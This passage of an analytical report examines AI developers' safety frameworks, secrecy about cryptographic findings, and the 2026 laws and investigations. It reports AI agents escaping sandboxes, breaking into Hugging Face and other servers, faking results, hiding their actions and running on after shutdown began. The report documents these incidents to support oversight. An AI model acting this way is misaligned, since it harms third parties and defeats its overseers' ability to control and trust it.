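### Weaknesses that Anthropic announced openly

Anthropic had disclosed other cryptographic findings much more freely. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, describes two attacks that researchers found using Claude Mythos Preview. Neither attack affected a system in use. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher.

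Anthropic also named the algorithms in its November papers on lattices, whose findings outside cryptographers did not consider a threat to systems in use. The company seems to follow an informal rule of naming an algorithm unless the finding may put existing systems at risk. The rule is sensible up to a point, but it means the public learns the least about the weaknesses that affect it most.

When security researchers find an ordinary software flaw, they usually tell the maker privately and publish after a fix or an agreed deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives makers 90 days. The deadline protects the public from makers that would rather do nothing. But no single maker can fix a cryptographic algorithm, and replacing one across the internet takes far longer than 90 days. Anthropic and OpenAI told the government instead and have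 announced no date for publishing the details.

Secrecy also makes the findings hard to check. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained the problem in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). Anyone can verify a complete attack, such as the one on a weaker version of HAWK, by running the code to see whether it recovers the key. A subtler speed-up may need a formal proof, and experts still have to check that the proof addresses the right question. For the December findings, the public has neither code nor proof and must rely on the companies and the two governments.

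### The argument over secrecy

Delaying publication is attractive when there is no patch, because the method would help attackers immediately, while defenders would need years to replace the algorithm. Defenders could not simply repair the flaw with early access to a strong model, as members of Project Glasswing did with software. Even naming the algorithm would show rivals where to look. VandeHei reports that US intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to make its own progress.

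Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, favours careful disclosure of weaknesses but opposes slowing the research that finds them. Her essay *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that attempts to break cryptography make it stronger, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Cryptographers trust an algorithm because many capable people have tried to break it and failed. If the most capable researchers stop trying, people may keep trusting an algorithm that is weak. Anthropic and OpenAI cited the essay in their joint statement, although both had reportedly paused such research.

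Green had been optimistic in July for a related reason. He wrote, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that this was an ideal time for AI to get good at attacking cryptography because the world was already replacing its older algorithms. Researchers could find weaknesses in the replacements before everyone depended on them. A pause would give up part of that benefit.

How long secrecy helps depends heavily on how likely others are to rediscover the weaknesses. Two companies found weaknesses separately, but they haven't said whether they found the same ones. If they did, other developers with similar models could probably find them soon, and secrecy would not last long. If they found different ones, secrecy might last longer, but there would be more weaknesses to worry about.

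A long pause could also use up the advantage it is meant to protect. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese researchers kept working on cryptography throughout, the pause would have used up about two thirds of that lead. This comparison is rough because the lead in cryptography may differ from the general lead in AI.

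Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, objects to the secrecy itself. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that partial disclosure has left people to piece together the truth from hints:

| Person | What they said | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare | Assume that RSA and elliptic curves are both affected | A confidential briefing |
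| Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a major cryptography library | The discovery may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer | Which algorithms the NSA's guidance singled out |
| Bruce Schneier, a security expert | P-256, a common elliptic curve, is "broken" in the cryptographers' sense | An unnamed source |
| Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA | People are reading too much into the warnings | No source given |

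Soghoian fears that a rushed replacement of the weakened cryptography would cost more than a planned one and take important systems offline. He wants the government to brief cryptographers, let them speak, and make NIST its public spokesman instead of the NSA. The NSA has a conflict of interest because it both protects American communications and breaks other people's codes. Nobody without access to classified information knows whether the NSA had already found these weaknesses.

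Keeping the method secret for now seems right, since publishing it would help attackers more than defenders. The case for hiding the algorithm's name is weaker, because an organisation that can't replace everything at once needs to know where to start, and rivals can read the same hints as everyone else. A pause on research is the hardest measure to justify, unless the companies' security is so poor that thieves would get the results before defenders could use them. The NSA may have evidence of that, but it hasn't published any.

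### A danger outside the written thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI say they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, but they probably had no written threshold for these abilities. Anthropic's July results had already shown that such tests could produce real discoveries. The US government was also preparing, and in June President Trump had signed an order to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography.

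OpenAI's 2025 definition of Critical requires working exploits or complete attacks. A mathematical shortcut that still takes too long to use would not qualify, although it could eventually weaken far more systems than any single exploit. As of April, Anthropic's framework had no hacking threshold.

A new threshold would solve only part of the problem. Safety frameworks mainly cover how to protect, restrict or withhold a dangerous model, but researchers would still know about a discovery even if the model were withheld. Developers also need rules on whom to tell about the discovery, who may continue the research, and when to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI settled at least some of these questions privately with the government. If the NSA's reported proposals take effect, the agency will routinely see such findings first.

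## How far written safety rules look ahead

Anthropic and OpenAI apparently had no written rule for a discovery like the cryptographic weaknesses. Their safety frameworks do contain provisions, some dating from 2023, for dangers that have not yet appeared. The provisions include regular tests during training, safety margins, forecasts and a search for unlisted risks. Both companies have since loosened or dropped several of them, partly because they proved hard to carry out.

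### The first frameworks

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). The framework set out safeguards for the company's current models (ASL-2) and for the next level (ASL-3), and left the higher levels for later. The company compared this to "building the airplane while flying it". To keep the rules ahead of the models, it promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model, and to do the same at each later level. It also promised to pause training before a model's abilities outgrew the existing security measures.

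OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The company planned to forecast how risks were likely to develop, so that it had time to prepare safeguards. It called its list of dangers "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised a continual search for "unknown unknowns". Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024. Its alert thresholds are set below the critical levels and serve much the same purpose as a safety margin.

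### How a margin should give warning

Anthropic and OpenAI measured progress in effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted upwards for better algorithms. Anthropic tested its models after every fourfold increase and aimed to trigger a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase away from being dangerous.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. The warning line is then at 100. In the worst case, the company tests a model at 99 units, finds nothing, and tests it again at 396. This time the model triggers the warning, and there is still some room left:

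smallest remaining margin = 6 / 4 = 1.5

OpenAI planned to test at every doubling, according to a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. With the same margin, OpenAI would have tested at 198 and 396 units before the danger arrived.

This works only if a model's ability depends on how much training it has had. Davidson and colleagues found that better prompts, tools and similar techniques often improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and sometimes as much as a twentyfold one. A twentyfold gain would lift the model at 99 units to the equivalent of 1,980, more than three times the danger level, without any of the extra training that prompts a new test. A fivefold gain would take it to the equivalent of 495, just inside the margin, and another 21% of training would then make it dangerous long before the next scheduled test.

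Anthropic had foreseen part of this problem. It counted a model as ASL-3 if extra techniques could bring it to the dangerous level for less than 1% of its training cost. But Anthropic could include only the techniques it knew about at the time. It repeated its tests every three months to account for later ones, so a technique invented just after a test could go unexamined for most of that period.

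In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that advances in reasoning could now "unlock new capabilities without as much training" as before. Its rules from that month no longer tie tests to set increases in compute. They cover every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, major new agents (even those used only internally), and small updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". The last category is a little circular, because OpenAI has to test an update before it can know whether the increase was unexpected.

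### Why Anthropic gave up the margin

Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin in October 2024, after reviewing its first year under the policy. According to the review (Anthropic, 2026), the company had never designed its tests in one field to establish the margin, because it could not confidently predict one with its methods. The review also found that some tests had left out basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts, and that one round of testing had finished three days late.

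The new policy called for informal estimates of how further training and research would affect a model's results. It also doubled the time between tests to six months. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that testing every three months had pushed staff to run tests often when they could have been improving the tests.

Anthropic was right to stop promising a number it could not measure. A false margin may be worse than none, because people rely on it. But outsiders can hardly check an informal estimate, and the company justified the change partly by saying that abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, though it added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. Sixteen months after the change, its staff began using Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking skill was well ahead of the trend.

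### OpenAI's search for unlisted risks

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced its promise to look for unknown unknowns with five criteria that a danger must meet before the company formally tracks it. Among other things, somebody must be able to describe how the harm would come about, and OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant ability. An unknown risk fails both requirements by definition. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique of the revision, says that the new method for handling unknown unknowns is to "revise the framework once they become known", which defeats the purpose of the original category.

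The criticism is fair, though the old promise committed OpenAI to very little. It required a process but did not say what the process had to produce or what would happen if it found something. OpenAI also created a list of research categories, risks it wants to study but does not yet track formally. These include a model's ability to carry out a long attack without human direction and to undermine the safeguards placed on it.

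These additions were quite far-sighted. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI warned that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy might get past sandboxes and monitoring, which would weaken the company's ability to control every other risk. The warning nearly describes the Hugging Face incident, which happened fifteen months later, but OpenAI had not turned it into a rule that covered its own hacking tests.

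Forecasting has a better record. OpenAI predicted in early 2025 that its models would soon be able to help novices with biological weapons, and it had safeguards ready by July. The danger was already on the list, and progress was fairly steady. Under the framework, staff were also to begin work on safeguards once a model seemed likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but Astra reached it before the update.

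OpenAI had also changed its definition of Critical. In 2023, a model could qualify by writing working exploits for unknown flaws "across all software projects". In 2025, OpenAI changed the scope to many well-protected critical systems. Hardly any model could have met the original definition, so the revision made the threshold more useful as a warning.

### What Anthropic's third version changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 still committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, and the company no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone.

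Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its models had approached thresholds without clearly crossing them, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. Governments had also moved slowly, and a single company probably could not provide some of the protections that higher levels would need. On this last point, Anthropic cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

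The main argument was that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the strongest models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements had been distorting Anthropic's safety work. GovAI, an AI policy research centre, cautiously agreed in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated the change as a matter of trust because Anthropic had abandoned public promises.

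Anthropic's point about ambiguous thresholds is well supported, since the biology tests of 2025 and the staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 both showed the problem. The competition argument is plausible but had less evidence behind it, and Anthropic wrote in its own policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". OpenAI later held back work on Astra for several weeks and still released it as a leading model, so it seems a lab can pause briefly and stay competitive, though it might not after pausing for a year.

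Version 3 also added requirements for Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed. This improves on rules that applied mainly at release. But the 30 days begin only when the company reaches that conclusion, however long that takes. A jump in hacking skill alone would not trigger the rule for an internal model, because the July 2026 version still had no threshold for hacking, three months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview.

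Anthropic must get an outside review if a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the public report leaves out important information. Since April 2026 it must also arrange one, public or private, whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for it. The threshold for automated research has been hard to define. Anthropic's example starts with a year in which computing power and algorithms each improve threefold, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate of progress would mean fitting two such years into one:

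9 × 9 = 81

In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that a model doesn't cross the threshold if it only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. If progress without AI would have fallen to threefold a year, but AI tools kept it at ninefold, AI would have doubled the rate of progress, since ninefold growth is two threefold gains. The model still would not cross the threshold. This makes sense if the aim is to detect runaway acceleration, but it also means AI could be doing half the work of advancing the field before the strictest rules took effect.

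### When the rules changed

Several revisions came close to events that tested them:

| Date | Change | Nearby event |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic drops its promise to define each level's tests before it develops models at the level below | It activates ASL-3 less than two months later |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion as a severe risk | Its unusually flattering GPT-4o update begins nine days later |
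| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop | It activates ASL-3 the same month |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pause commitment | Its staff get access to Mythos Preview the same day |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic lets a Risk Report cover events only up to 30 days before publication | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face three days later |
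| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI says it is rewriting its framework | It had warned 11 days earlier that Astra might be Critical |

Some of these are surely coincidences. Karnofsky had been arguing for Anthropic's rewrite for about a year, and flattery is not the kind of persuasion OpenAI had been tracking. The two changes Anthropic made in spring 2025 are harder to dismiss as coincidence, because both removed duties that were about to apply. Anthropic had a reasonable argument for each. It said thresholds do not fall naturally into levels, and the March revision did add a higher threshold for biological weapons. It also thought attackers were more likely to get dangerous help through a jailbreak than through an employee who stole the model. But a company is not very constrained by rules it can amend shortly before they take effect.

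Because of the July change, Anthropic's August report covered events only up to 15 July, exactly 30 days before it came out. Anthropic therefore did not have to include a full account of incidents it discovered later that month.

OpenAI plans to rewrite its safety framework, most of which dates from 2023. The rewrite may close the gap that made the early safety margins fail. Axios reports that the company is applying stronger safeguards when it scales up post-training, the stage after the main training run, and is introducing them earlier in development.

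Google DeepMind has widened its safety framework. Version 3.0, which METR reviewed in December 2025, covers harmful manipulation and misalignment as well as weapons, hacking and machine-learning research. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own list in April 2025. The two companies therefore disagree about which dangers belong in a safety framework, and one may not formally measure a risk that the other tracks.

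### What the law adds

Governments have begun to make parts of these frameworks compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic risk. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and give them 72 hours to report an incident. A first violation can cost up to $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for a company just over that threshold. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits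 of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

The European Union can impose much larger penalties. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

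The EU's code of practice for these models also requires companies that sign it to define, for each serious risk, at least one measurable tier that their model has not reached. Anthropic made a similar promise but dropped it in March 2025. OpenAI's framework has a gap by this standard because it has no level above Critical. Once Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI had no higher tier to use as a warning of the next jump.

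The American laws largely let developers write their own thresholds. Anthropic addresses its legal duties in a separate compliance document and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so it can loosen the policy without necessarily breaking the law. But when the law requires a company to follow its published framework, the company risks a penalty as well as criticism if it doesn't.

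### Incidents during testing

Most of the break-ins of 2026 happened during tests, and it is unclear how far the laws cover them. *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response* (Whitford, 2026) says that American lawmakers have difficulty with serious incidents in testing or training that pose no imminent catastrophic risk. A law that requires reports only of catastrophes and near-catastrophes may miss the smaller failures that come first.

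Reporting deadlines would have changed some disclosures more than others. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in one day after discovering it, and Anthropic published its first three incidents within about a week. Google knew about Gemini's break-ins by July but did not confirm them until 18 September, at least seven weeks later. Under either state deadline, Google would have had to report them to officials sooner if the law had covered them. A company cannot report an incident it has not noticed, whatever the deadline, and Anthropic did not find its January break-in until August.

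In Europe, the dispute is over an exemption for research. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, while some lawyers argued that the exemption puts such tests beyond the law's reach. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. An exemption makes sense for experiments that affect only the researchers, but it is much harder to justify once a model has entered another company's servers, because the harm to the victim is the same whether or not the model was on sale.

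Members of the US Congress have proposed stronger powers. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) argues that a person who did what OpenAI's models did would have committed a felony. A shutdown law that exempted testing would not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in or to any of Anthropic's four incidents. Even without that exemption, a company has to know what to shut down, and OpenAI found another version of its research model still running ten days after it began stopping the tests.

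According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, Congress was unlikely to pass an AI safety law before the November elections. But Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the incident as part of a planned Senate investigation.

### Investigations from outside

METR wants developers to keep systematic records of misbehaviour by AI agents and to investigate the worst cases thoroughly, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. The Decoder reports that these investigations would cover what the model did, how its reasoning developed and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators would also examine which part of its training encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause.

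METR had good evidence that such records would be useful. In May 2026, it published a report on 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' wishes, including by escaping from sandboxes, faking results and trying to cover up their actions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all supplied information for the report. Two months later, OpenAI's agents did all of these things in one week. The report had not led OpenAI to monitor its hacking tests.

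*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) draws on aviation, healthcare and industry, where formal systems collect reports of near-misses as well as accidents. Investigators can study one case closely or look for causes that many cases share. Near-misses are especially useful for anticipating surprises because they are more common than disasters and people can learn from them before anyone is hurt.

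The chief obstacle is outside investigators' limited access. When METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's agents, the agreement excluded training, safeguards and the company's response from the review. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) cites Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. Fortune called for a regulator with the power to demand evidence.

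A full investigation could also take weeks or months, as METR acknowledges, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. Delay matters less in aviation, because an aircraft design stays in service for decades and a late finding can still protect passengers. METR suggests publishing basic facts from a narrower inquiry first. The full investigation is still worthwhile if it finds a fault in training, because a developer may reuse the same training environments for its next model. Giving investigators access to training data would also expose trade secrets and perhaps dangerous information. That risk is a good reason to vet investigators and restrict what they publish, but it does little to justify letting the company choose which questions they may ask.

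### Slowing down together

If competition stops a company from pausing alone, the obvious remedy is an agreement among several companies. In September 2026, legislators from California, New York and Illinois called on the leading developers to form an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The legislators called the behaviour of OpenAI's agents a "warning shot".

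Anthropic's policy already contains some promises that depend on its competitors, mainly for models that cross the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay such a model until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained or no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make that case, it will delay until it can too. Neither promise covers a close race in which some competitors are careless, the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the unconditional pledge. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in other cases.

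OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must announce the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions limit how far competition can weaken safeguards, but each poorly protected release could still lower the standard a little.

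Companies that agree to slow down may also break competition law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claimed that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

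Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable because an agreement to delay dangerous models could also protect the largest companies from competition. Sharing incident reports and test methods should be much easier to defend than agreeing on release dates, since it does not require anyone to sell less. Such sharing would also have helped in 2026, when Anthropic searched its own records for break-ins only after OpenAI had announced one.
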